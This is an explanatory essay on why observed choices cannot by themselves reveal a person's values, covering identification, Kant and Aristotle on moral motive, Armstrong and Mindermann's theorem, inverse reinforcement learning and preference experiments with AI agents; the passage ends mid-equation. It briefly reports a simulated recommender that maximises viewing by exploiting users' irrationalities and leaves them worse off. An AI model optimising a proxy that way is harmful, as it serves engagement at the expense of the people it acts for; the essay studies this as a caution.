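# Telling moral motivation from habit, constraint and ignorance in observed behaviour

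## What has to be told apart in an observed choice

Inferring values from behaviour means working out what someone cares about from what she does. Economists do it when they estimate preferences from purchases, engineers when they train a machine on human demonstrations, and everybody else when they judge a colleague's character. A value here is something a person cares about for its own sake. Her options, beliefs and habits are distinct from her values but also affect what she does, and an act can look the same whichever of these produced it.

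A diner eats lunch in the same canteen every working day, and on 20 of 20 days she has taken the vegetarian dish. She may object to how farmers keep animals, or be unable to afford the more expensive meat dish. She may also choose by habit, or not know that the canteen serves meat, because the meat counter is around a corner. An observer at the till would record the same 20 lunches in each case.

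### Four explanations, and what would change her lunch

The explanations lead to different predictions when something in the canteen changes. If a value explains her lunches, she will stop taking the vegetarian dish only when the choice no longer affects what she cares about. A constraint is a limit on her options, such as money, law, enforcement or what is on offer, and if a constraint explains her lunches, she will switch when the limit is removed. A habit is a response that its usual setting triggers because she has repeated it there. It can persist after she has stopped wanting the outcome, but it weakens when the setting changes. Ignorance means missing or false beliefs about the options or their consequences, and telling her the facts can correct it.

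The table gives the prediction for each explanation on its own. It assumes that a diner without the objection would rather eat meat.

| What changes | She objects to how farmers keep animals | She can't afford meat | She chooses by habit | She doesn't know about the meat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The meat dish drops to the same price | Stays | Switches | Stays, at least at first | Stays |
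| A colleague mentions the other counter | Stays | Stays | Stays, at least at first | Switches |
| The vegetarian dish moves to a different place | Follows the dish | Follows the dish | Chooses afresh, may switch | Follows the dish, unless she comes across the meat |
| She hears that the meat now comes from farms she approves of | Switches | Stays | Stays, at least at first | Switches |

A change must affect only one explanation to separate it from the others. The news in the last row does not do this, because diners who hear about the farms also learn that there is meat. It therefore changes what two of the four diners choose, for different reasons. A poster advertising cheaper meat would have the same problem.

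A causal diagram of a diner's choice has a box each for her values, beliefs, options and past choices, with an arrow from each to a fifth box, the act. The observer sees only the act. The first four can also affect one another. Years on a student budget (options) can leave a routine behind (past choices), and someone who objects to meat has little reason to find out where it is sold nearby, so her values can keep her ignorant. Several causes can therefore be present at once, each sufficient for the act. A diner who objects to animal farming and is also broke will still go without meat when its price falls. That shows that money isn't the whole explanation, but leaves open whether she could have afforded the meat at the old price.

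### Why more days of the same data don't help

Statisticians and economists call this an identification problem. An answer is identified if it is the only one consistent with the stated assumptions and an unlimited amount of the type of data at hand (Lewbel 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). If two different answers imply the same data even then, they are observationally equivalent, and no statistical method can tell them apart.

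Even unlimited data of this kind from the canteen would show only how often she takes the vegetarian dish at today's prices, with today's signs and counters. If the days are independent, 20 vegetarian lunches out of 20 are compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true rate of meat lunches as high as 14%, and 200 out of 200 with a rate as high as about 1.5%. But all four explanations imply a rate of meat lunches at or near zero, so the more precise measurement doesn't help to choose between them. An observation shifts the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probability under one to its probability under the other. Here that ratio is 1 every day, so the odds are the same after 200 days as they were at the start.

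The textbook example in economics has the same problem. Prices and quantities depend on both supply and demand. Lewbel credits Philip Wright with noticing in 1915 that figures which seemed to show buyers wanting more pig iron at higher prices really showed the supply curve, because it was demand that had shifted. More sales figures of the same kind would only have made the estimate of that supply curve more precise.

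Data of a different type, or an assumption, can help. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a man called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can holds tuna. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies has grounds to think he made a mistake, but that knowledge didn't come from watching him take the can. Experiments require assumptions too, because identification always requires a model, as Lewbel says, even in a pure experiment. Suppose the canteen flips a coin each morning to decide whether to put up a sign for the meat counter. Comparing the days with and without the sign gives its effect. Reading that effect as evidence of earlier ignorance still requires assuming that the sign informed her and didn't simply make her hungry for meat.

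### Policy, reward function and planner

Economics and machine learning have a common vocabulary for such models. A policy is the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. (Economists ordinarily use the word for taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.) A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation for how much the agent values it; economists call this utility. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds the planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy.

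The four explanations belong to different parts of this scheme. Her objection to animal farming is part of the reward function. A shortage of money leaves fewer feasible actions. Ignorance means the planner works from wrong information about which actions are available or what will follow from them. Habit is a planner that repeats what it did last time in the same place and makes little use of the reward function.

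Twenty lunches reveal only one entry in her policy. The complete policy would also include what she does when meat is cheap, or when there is a sign, and those entries would help a good deal in judging whether money or ignorance explains her choice. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who knows the whole policy can't deduce the reward function without assumptions about the planner. A woman who takes the vegetarian dish in every circumstance could have a firm objection to meat and a sound planner, or no objection and a very rigid planner.

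The commonest assumption about the planner is the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality. Better options are chosen more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is what action a is worth to the agent in situation s, including its later consequences, and the sum runs over every option b she has. With two dishes, how often she takes each depends only on the difference in their values. If they are worth the same to her, she takes each half the time. If the vegetarian dish is worth one unit more, she takes it on 73% of days, and if it is worth three units more, on 95%. The size of the unit depends on how noisy her choices are.

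The two fields interpret the spread differently. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, the agent picks her best option every time, and her behaviour looks random only because outsiders don't see everything she sees. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the same rule as a model of noisy, imperfect rationality. A single meat lunch on day 21 might then be a slip, whereas in the economic models it would be a choice made for a reason outsiders can't see.

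Either way, an observer who applied the rule to the diner, assuming she knew of both dishes and could afford either, would conclude that she strongly prefers vegetarian food. If she is short of money, that conclusion is false, and observing another 200 lunches would only make the observer more confident in it.

### What makes a motive moral

The diner's choice may reflect a value that isn't moral, such as a love of lentils. Her motive is moral when she acts because she thinks it is right or for the good of others, and not because of reward, reputation or pressure. If she takes the vegetarian dish because her vegan manager is sitting at the next table, she will pass the price test and the information test without having a moral motive.

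The classic case is Kant's honest shopkeeper. *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* describes a tradesman who charges everyone, even a child, the same fixed price. His customers get honest service, but this gives no reason to believe that he acts from duty, since his own interest also requires honesty in a busy market. The philosopher Velleman restates the contrast with two shopkeepers. One gives correct change to attract more customers. The other would prefer to shortchange them and refrains only because it is forbidden. For Kant, only the second shopkeeper's act has moral worth, but an observer cannot tell the two apart as long as honesty pays.

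Kant concludes that his tradesman acted merely from self-interest. The conduct alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a man of principle would charge the same prices. Kant is more careful in his general position, which is that it is "absolutely impossible to make out by experience with complete certainty" that any act rested on duty alone. He extends the doubt to one's own case, because a hidden impulse of self-love can escape the sharpest self-examination. So even a sincere answer from the diner about why she eats as she does would not be conclusive. Kant's argument only rules out certainty, though, and someone who has to judge the diner can settle for a probable answer.

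Kant's standard is also narrower than the definition above. He denies true moral worth to a philanthropist who helps others out of natural sympathy, even though he considers such help amiable. A diner moved by pity for calves therefore has a moral motive under the broader definition but not under Kant's.

### When habit and moral motivation coincide

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that moral virtue comes about through habit: people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. He would therefore reject the opposition drawn so far between habit and moral motivation. To be just, a person must also know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. The last condition makes a settled disposition part of being virtuous. A diner who picks the vegetarian dish without thinking may have absorbed her objection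 to factory farming so fully that she no longer needs to think about it.

"Habit" has two senses here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) contrasts a virtue, which goes "all the way down", with a habit such as being a tea-drinker. The virtuous person accepts certain considerations as reasons, and they shape what she notices and feels as well as what she does. In the abstract of a 2003 article listed on PhilArchive, Bill Pollard describes acting habitually, in the ordinary sense, as doing what one has done before in similar contexts without thinking about it, and observes that virtuous acts seem to be both habitual and rational. If so, the speed or thoughtlessness of a choice can't distinguish virtue from mere routine, but sensitivity to reasons might. Once told that the cook makes the vegetarian dish with chicken stock from a battery farm, the diner will put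 the plate back if she chose it out of virtue, and will probably eat it if she chose it only out of routine.

Aristotelians agree with Kant that a shopkeeper who is honest because honesty is good policy isn't an honest man. They disagree with him about Velleman's other shopkeeper, who would like to cheat but holds back. A virtue ethicist considers this man merely continent, because he has to master a temptation that a fully honest person wouldn't feel. So visible struggle is poor evidence by itself. Kant sees moral worth most clearly where inclination is absent or opposes the act, while an Aristotelian asks whether the circumstances or the man's own character made the act hard.

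The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls it reckless to attribute a virtue on the basis of one act or even a series of similar acts. The 20 lunches are such a series. Someone who values honesty also chooses honest friends and takes no pleasure in stories of successful fraud. For the diner, the useful evidence would be which eggs she buys and how she reacts to a film about a slaughterhouse.

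### Masha

Even a full account of someone's mind can leave her values in dispute. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely kept the religious law. She later became an atheist and now disavows the rule that separates meat from dairy, and her conscious thoughts and feelings fit her secular life. Yet she still counts days from sunset, and when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "should I have meat or dairy?" The question affects what she eats, since asking "spicy or not?" would have led her to a different meal.

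On Aronowitz's account, the way a person divides up her options is part of what she values, so Masha is ambivalent. She has moved on in one sense but still cares in another. The more obvious verdict, that Masha values a secular life and the rest is left over from her past, follows from any theory that locates a person's values wholly in the rewards her mind currently assigns. Aronowitz cites Julia Haas and Timothy Schroeder for sophisticated theories of this kind.

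The argument rests on a comparison between people and a designed agent. An engineer who builds a robot to escape hedge mazes can fix the reward first and then choose whatever map of the maze serves it best, so the map reflects the robot's values and adds nothing to them. The maps people use to divide up the world come from language, culture and personal history, and they carry information that a person's current rewards don't supply. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching films tended to mark a new event when a moving figure changed direction, while German speakers did not, apparently in line with how their languages describe motion.

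The evidence supports the claim that the divisions have other sources. It is less clear whether that makes them values, since a defender of the obvious verdict can accept every finding and still call Masha's question a habit of thought. Aronowitz also knows of no experiment on whether disavowed values in particular survive in this way. The practical difference is that on the obvious verdict Masha should respond to the mismatch by updating her way of planning, whereas on Aronowitz's she could just as reasonably move back towards her old commitments. More observation won't resolve this disagreement, because the parties already agree on the facts about her. Resolving it takes a normative assumption about what counts as a person's value or mistake, which can't be derived from behaviour.

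### Why the answer matters

The plainest reason to distinguish the causes of a choice is to predict what people will do when conditions change. A canteen manager who wants to know how cheaper meat would affect sales needs to know why people now avoid it, and can't learn this from past sales at a constant price. Governments face the same problem. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little over time, so past data couldn't show the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences and simulated their behaviour under other tax rates. The simulations indicated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. This forecast depends on the estimated preferences being right.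 If owners had kept old cars out of habit, and the model had treated this as a liking for old cars, it would have predicted their response wrongly.

Praise and blame also depend on why someone made a choice. Aristotle observes that people are praised and blamed for their virtues and vices, not for merely feeling fear or anger. A diner who can't afford meat deserves no credit for mercy to animals. Virtue ethicists hold adults responsible for some of their ignorance. A diner who never heard of the alternative isn't to blame, but one who has deliberately avoided finding out how her food is produced may be.

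These distinctions matter most directly for machines that act for people, because they act on the values they infer. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour, already works at large scale. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A driver who avoids a road because she wrongly thinks it is closed produces the same trip data as one who dislikes it, and the mistake delays her by a few minutes. De Font-Reaulx describes a harder case, in which a man values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. An assistant that relied on his behaviour alone would keep him supplied. One that recognised the false belief would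 still have to determine whether to act on his current wish or on the one he would have if he knew the health effects.

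## Why behaviour alone cannot fix a person's values, and what can fill the gap

The proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even the diner's whole policy can't reveal her values takes only a few lines.

### Any values fit any behaviour

They describe a person as a pair (p, R) of planner and reward function, with rewards between −1 and 1, and write p(R) for the policy that the planner produces from R. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including her skill, biases, false beliefs and habits. A pair is compatible with the evidence when p(R) = π, where π is the policy the observer sees. The observer also knows the environment perfectly, including prices and what is on offer, so constraints cause no confusion. The observer must still work out how much of her behaviour comes from R and how much from p.

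Every reward function fits some planner, even a reward function on which she loves meat and can't stand vegetables. Let p be a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for any reward function R, so the pair is compatible with everything she does. This is the complete proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial.

The proof uses a planner that ignores its input, which is hardly a planner, but the problem remains even if the planner has to respond to rewards. Suppose the diner takes the vegetarian dish on ordinary days, still takes it when meat is half price, and takes meat whenever a sign points to the meat counter. Most people would conclude that she likes meat and hadn't known it was there. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs of planner and reward, which they call degenerate, that would produce the same lunches. The table lists the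 rewards paired with each planner.

| Situation | What she takes | Rewards with the indifferent planner | Rewards with the greedy planner | Rewards with the anti-greedy planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | Vegetarian | Vegetarian 0, meat 0 | Vegetarian 1, meat 0 | Vegetarian −1, meat 0 |
| Meat at half price | Vegetarian | Vegetarian 0, meat 0 | Vegetarian 1, meat 0 | Vegetarian −1, meat 0 |
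| Sign for the meat counter | Meat | Vegetarian 0, meat 0 | Vegetarian 0, meat 1 | Vegetarian 0, meat −1 |

Under the indifferent planner from the proof, she values nothing and her lunches are a fixed routine. The greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 to whatever she does. On this account she is perfectly rational, every lunch was what she wanted, and the sign changed her tastes. The anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest reward, so every day she gets the dish she values less. Further observations would only add rows to the table, and the same recipes would fill them in.

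The trick behind the anti-greedy pair also works on sensible explanations. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. Applying −p to −R flips the signs twice, so it produces the same behaviour as applying p to R. The explanation most people would accept, that she likes meat but didn't know about it, therefore has an exact opposite, in which she dislikes meat but reliably goes and gets it once she knows where it is.

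Working with probabilities doesn't help either. To judge how likely her behaviour is given some set of values, an observer has to add up over all the planners she might have, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum has no value without the weights P(p), and her behaviour can't supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's point that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions. This ambiguity is also worse than the familiar one that remains when the planner is known. For example, doubling all of someone's rewards changes none of her best choices, but it still leaves it clear whether she wants meat.

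### How wrong a helper could be

Suppose a machine orders lunch for her. Its regret is the reward she misses because the machine didn't do the best thing for her. If m is the machine's policy, V(m, R) the total reward she can expect from it, and V*(R) the most she could get from any policy, then

Reg(m, R) = V*(R) − V(m, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on this quantity from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

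max over R of Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ × (max over m′ and R of Reg(m′, R))

The figure is half because flipping the sign of every reward also flips the sign of every policy's value. Let R be the reward function that allows the largest regret. The machine's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the difference in value between the best and worst policies under R, which is the largest possible regret. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of that maximum.

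For a single lunch with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when she gets a dish she loathes instead of one she loves. A machine that always orders the vegetarian dish risks a regret of 2, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no machine can guarantee less. These are worst cases over all reward functions, including absurd ones, so they are no reason to expect such a large loss from a machine with any sensible idea of what people like.

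Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove a similar bound for ordinary records such as a diary. Two possible worlds can produce the same records with the same probabilities even though different actions are right for the person in each. In the first, the diner objects to animal farming and the machine should order the vegetarian dish. In the second, she doesn't know about the meat and the machine should order the meat. Because the records don't distinguish the two worlds, the machine orders the vegetarian dish with the same probability, q, in both. It is therefore right with probability q in the first world and at most 1 − q in the second. At least one of these probabilities is no more than a half, so the machine errs at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. More records of the same kind don't change this result.

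Their example is a diarist deciding whether to join a church. Two worlds can share every message and every reported feeling and still differ in a preference about commitment that the diarist hasn't expressed. Another description of the same friendly dinner won't show which of the two worlds the diarist is in.

This too is a worst case. If nine in ten diners with records like hers object to animal farming, a machine that assumes she does will be right 90% of the time. But it is then relying on a fact about other diners that isn't in her records. Alpay and Alpay add that interventions, reliable statements of preference or justified restrictions on the possible worlds can also break the tie. Their observer can learn something by putting up a sign, because a passive record doesn't show how she would respond to it. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer would learn nothing from the same experiment,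 because it already knows what she would do.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

The degenerate pairs look contrived, but the main result of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that we can't rule them out by preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists normally deal with contrived ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

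They argue that any compatible pair (p, R) already contains the policy π, since applying p to R gives π. A program that describes the pair therefore needs only one more short instruction to produce the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are close to this minimum, because each can be built from the policy with a short instruction, such as "return π whatever the input" or "give 1 to whatever π does". A sensible pair also has to specify how far her behaviour falls short of what she wants in every situation, which the policy doesn't include. The sensible pair is therefore longer, and a learner that prefers short explanations will choose a degenerate one.

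Only part of this argument is proved, and the proof that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single character 0 could stand for the sensible pair, making it the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the short instructions add no more to a program's length than some constant that seems intuitively low. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but this probably matters little in practice, since finding the largest of several numbers takes a few lines in any language that programmers use.

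The claim that a reasonable pair must be complex is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They can't define the term more exactly, because doing so would come close to solving the whole problem. Instead they point to how much detail such judgements involve. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a buyer's values and biases would have to state the size of this effect for each product and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

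Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice, respondents disagreed about the right answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This disagreement is the best evidence for the conjecture, because if two judges would divide the same policy into values and mistakes differently, the division must depend on something that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their remaining argument, that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for millennia without finding one, is only suggestive.

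Even if the conjecture is false, the sign flip remains a problem. The reversed version of any explanation is about as simple as the original, so a learner that rejected all three degenerate pairs would still have to decide whether the diner likes or dislikes meat.

### Three ways around the theorem

The simplicity argument may prove too much. Physicists also explain what they observe with a pair, the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe. A degenerate alternative is a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, whatever the initial conditions. By the same reasoning, this list should be among the simplest explanations, yet nobody concludes that physicists should stop preferring simple laws.

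The likely reason is that the shortest program for the history of the universe runs the true laws on the true initial conditions. The shortest version of the list contains this program, so it is slightly longer. The same could be true of the diner. If the shortest program for her behaviour represents what she wants and then computes how someone with her limitations would pursue it, each degenerate pair is the sensible pair plus some padding, and a preference for simplicity would select the sensible one.

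Whether this reply succeeds depends on how people work. The shortest description of a chess program's moves probably consists of a goal and a method of search, but it is much less clear that a brain contains a reward function separate from the machinery that pursues it. If it doesn't, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may have nothing to do with planners and rewards, and the simplest pair could be degenerate. The reply also doesn't deal with the sign flip. "Maximise R" and "minimise −R" are about equally long, and which is shorter depends on the language, so it doesn't help that each extra bit halves an explanation's probability under the usual formula.

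Another approach is to look at how a person decides as well as what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and has to call or fold. Only one unlikely hand would beat her, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he will. In this hand the two motives have exactly opposite reward functions, but both lead her to call. Knowing her algorithm would show which motive she has, because if she wants the money she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, and if she wants to seduce Bob she estimates them from his manner and calls if they are bad.

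This works only if the parts of the algorithm mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't without a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Choosing that function raises the original problem again, although with much more evidence.

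Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest restricting the planner instead, by assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental capacity. A learner would then consider only the mistakes that a limited mind would have reason to make. A short memory might explain why the diner forgets the meat counter, but limited mental capacity doesn't explain why someone would reliably seek out the dish she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version in which people's biases made sense in their ancestors' environments. They object that it would be extremely difficult to carry out and that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. A learner could assume limited capacity without the claim about ancestors, but behaviour still couldn't confirm that assumption about the planner.

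### What people add when they judge each other

People judge each other's motives every day and often agree, even though Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by proposing that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people can't have learned them from observation.

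Two assumptions are enough to interpret the behaviour of the diner who takes meat only when there is a sign. The observer assumes that the sign affects what the diner knows but not her tastes. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, meaning that a factor affects behaviour through only one channel. The observer also assumes that when the diner knows about both dishes, she takes the one she values more. It follows that she prefers meat, because she takes it when there is a sign, and that she didn't know about the meat on the other days, because otherwise she would have taken it then too.

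Each of the strange explanations conflicts with one of these assumptions. The greedy pair works only if the sign changes her tastes. With the indifferent planner, she takes meat without valuing it more. In the reversed version of the sensible explanation, she knows about both dishes and takes the one she values less. Both assumptions are reasonable, but we can't derive either of them from observing her lunches.

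Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give everyday examples of assumptions that can fill the gap: that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing; that moral values matter more than tastes; and that people would want an observer to disregard their unconscious prejudices and fears.

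The assumption about shouting is largely a claim about how anger shows, and further evidence can support or undermine it. The ranking of morals above tastes cannot be tested in the same way. Suppose the diner says she objects to animal farming but has bacon every Friday. An observer who ranks moral values first will call the bacon a lapse, while another may call the objection half-hearted, and watching her for more Fridays will not settle which is right. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of such assumptions would be too complex to write by hand. They expect programmers to try some out, see what a system learns from human behaviour, and revise them.

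Agreement between judges is evidence that they share assumptions, but much weaker evidence that those assumptions are correct. Everyone in an office might wrongly think a quiet colleague is unfriendly because they all take quietness as a sign of unfriendliness.

A machine might absorb some of these shared assumptions from human writing. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life each would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model could do this without much insight into individuals. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks the popular option will match 70% of them, while two people picked at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).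 Knowing what most people want is still more useful than treating every reward function as equally likely, though it doesn't help with someone whose values are unusual.

### Discarding known mistakes

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rely on people's choices without trusting all of them. One option counts as better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. This test doesn't assume that a utility function lies behind her choices. An analyst can first discard choices she made under a known error, such as misunderstanding what the options were. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right.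 Because they step out by mistake, their choice isn't evidence that they want to be run over.

The diner's lunches on days without a sign are like the tourists' steps into the road. If the analyst discards those lunches, only the days with a sign remain, and on those days the diner always takes meat. Discarding them requires evidence that she didn't know about the meat, and the analyst has to get that evidence from something other than her choices, for instance by asking her what the canteen serves.

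The proposal requires an analyst to recognise certain failures, but not to have a complete theory of the planner that explains every decision. The theorem still applies, however, because the proposal assumes that the remaining choices are good evidence of what is better for the person. The analyst would keep the choices of a fully informed anti-greedy diner and infer the opposite of her values.

It also does little to resolve conflicts that involve no factual mistake. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that too, then leaves wishing there had been fewer chips. The guest knew what was in the bowl, so there is no false belief to correct. An analyst could discard the choices at the party as a failure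 of self-control, or disregard the later regret as a passing mood. If the guest sometimes takes more chips and sometimes asks a friend to move the bowl away, Bernheim and Rangel's comparison ranks neither option above the other. To rank them, the analyst needs an assumption about which moment's choice should count.

### Asking people, or watching them choose

An observer who asks a person what she values has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind before using her answer as evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's scheme, her answer is another action, which a planner produces just as it produces a choice of lunch. Gorman and Armstrong doubt that asking people or observing their choices is sufficient by itself, because people often don't state what they really want and often don't choose rationally.

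In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two methods in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Their bonus could depend on what the agents chose, so they had a reason to write clearly. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use these to score the agents. There were two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One was given only the person's first 13 choices, and the other only the written instructions.

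The agent given the choices predicted 74% of the new choices, and the agent given the prompt predicted 71%. The difference is small but statistically clear. An agent given no information about the person predicted 65%, so most of the accuracy came from general patterns in which lotteries people prefer. Answers to two well-chosen lottery questions were enough to match the accuracy of the prompt.

The average combines people with different results. The choices gave better predictions for 46% of them, the prompt for 28%, and the two did equally well for 27% (the figures are rounded). People were also poor at telling which group they were in. When one agent was better and people had to pick one to act for them, 56% picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

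Ellis and Huang conclude that people's main difficulty was putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote a description from the same 13 choices, an agent using it got 73%, about as much as an agent using the choices directly. So a written description can carry the information, but most people didn't write a good one in the time they spent. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for Claude's.

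The advantage of choices may not extend far beyond lotteries. A person's attitude to risk is simple enough that a standard economic model, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% of the new ones. Preferences in other areas involve more features. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) found in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* that when records of users' interactions were short, free-form descriptions of what users like gave substantially better predictions than a standard method that relies on those records. Descriptions remained competitive as the records grew, and combining the two worked best.

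Statements can also contain reasons, which a list of choices leaves out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a learner that treats preferences as basic misses the reasons and values behind them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism, that methods for training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging. If the diner says that she avoids meat because of how farmers keep animals, and means it, an observer can predict what she will do when the canteen changes its supplier, which would not be possible from her past lunches alone.

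### Accurate predictions and wrong values

Ellis and Huang scored their agents against what people chose later. This is the right test of whether an agent can imitate someone's choices, but not of whether it knows what the person values, because an agent also gets credit for predicting a mistake. Many of their subjects showed patterns like those in the Allais paradox, and for these people the choices had a larger advantage over the prompts. An agent that reproduces such a pattern gets the same score whether the pattern reflects an unusual attitude to risk or an error the person would want to correct.

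Gorman and Armstrong built a simulation in which prediction and benefit come apart completely. A system recommends one video a day to each of 150 users. Five features of a video relate to what the user enjoys, such as its genre and story, and five relate to the user's irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between the video and the user's irrationalities. Only Δ_R affects how much good the video does the user, and a score of 0 means that watching was no better or worse than doing something else.

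A system that knew everything about the users, and so could predict their viewing as well as the model allows, got them to finish about 77% of the videos, with an average score of about −2.4. A system that picked the video each user would most enjoy got them to finish only about 46%, with an average score of about +3. These results follow from how Gorman and Armstrong set up the model, so they aren't evidence about real viewers. But exchanging Δ_R and Δ_p in the formula leaves every viewing probability unchanged, so no one could tell from viewing data alone which five features the users enjoy and which five exploit them.

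Real data can mislead in the same way. Gorman and Armstrong cite an experiment in which some users clicked more because they had trouble finding what they wanted. A system that took clicks as a sign of satisfaction would have given them more of the same trouble.

Designers of AI agents already have to decide what an agent should do when a person's words and choices conflict, and that decision is a normative assumption even if they don't think of it as one. Ellis and Huang also gave agents a person's choices and prompt together. In the roughly one quarter of cases where the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference comes from how the two companies train their models. A person who delegates a decision to one of these agents therefore also accepts its assumption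 about whether to rely on what she said or what she did.

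## What can be recovered once a decision rule is assumed

If an observer knows nothing about how a person turns her preferences into choices, her behaviour is compatible with every reward function. Economists and machine-learning researchers usually get past this by assuming that people follow the softmax rule, take the future into account and know what their actions lead to. These assumptions rule out the strangest explanations, such as that a diner reliably picks the dish she likes least. They leave open whether a person values an act for itself or for what it will bring her later, which is often what someone judging her motives wants to know.

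### Two routes to one model

In 1987 the economist John Rust extended an existing model of one-off choices to decisions with lasting consequences, such as when to replace a bus engine. In theory, someone who plans perfectly has a single best action in each situation (barring ties), so people in the same situation should all do the same thing, but they don't. As Rawat and Rust explain, the solution was to add to each option's reward a random amount that the person knows and the researcher doesn't. If these amounts follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the person's choice probabilities follow the softmax rule.

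Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, partly to find reward functions for machines whose tasks are hard to specify by hand. They looked for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour scored clearly higher than every alternative, but real demonstrations are too noisy for this. By 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues had developed a method that takes all the policies matching the demonstrator on chosen features of the task and picks the most random one, to assume as little as possible beyond the data. That policy also follows the softmax rule.

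In the resulting model, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
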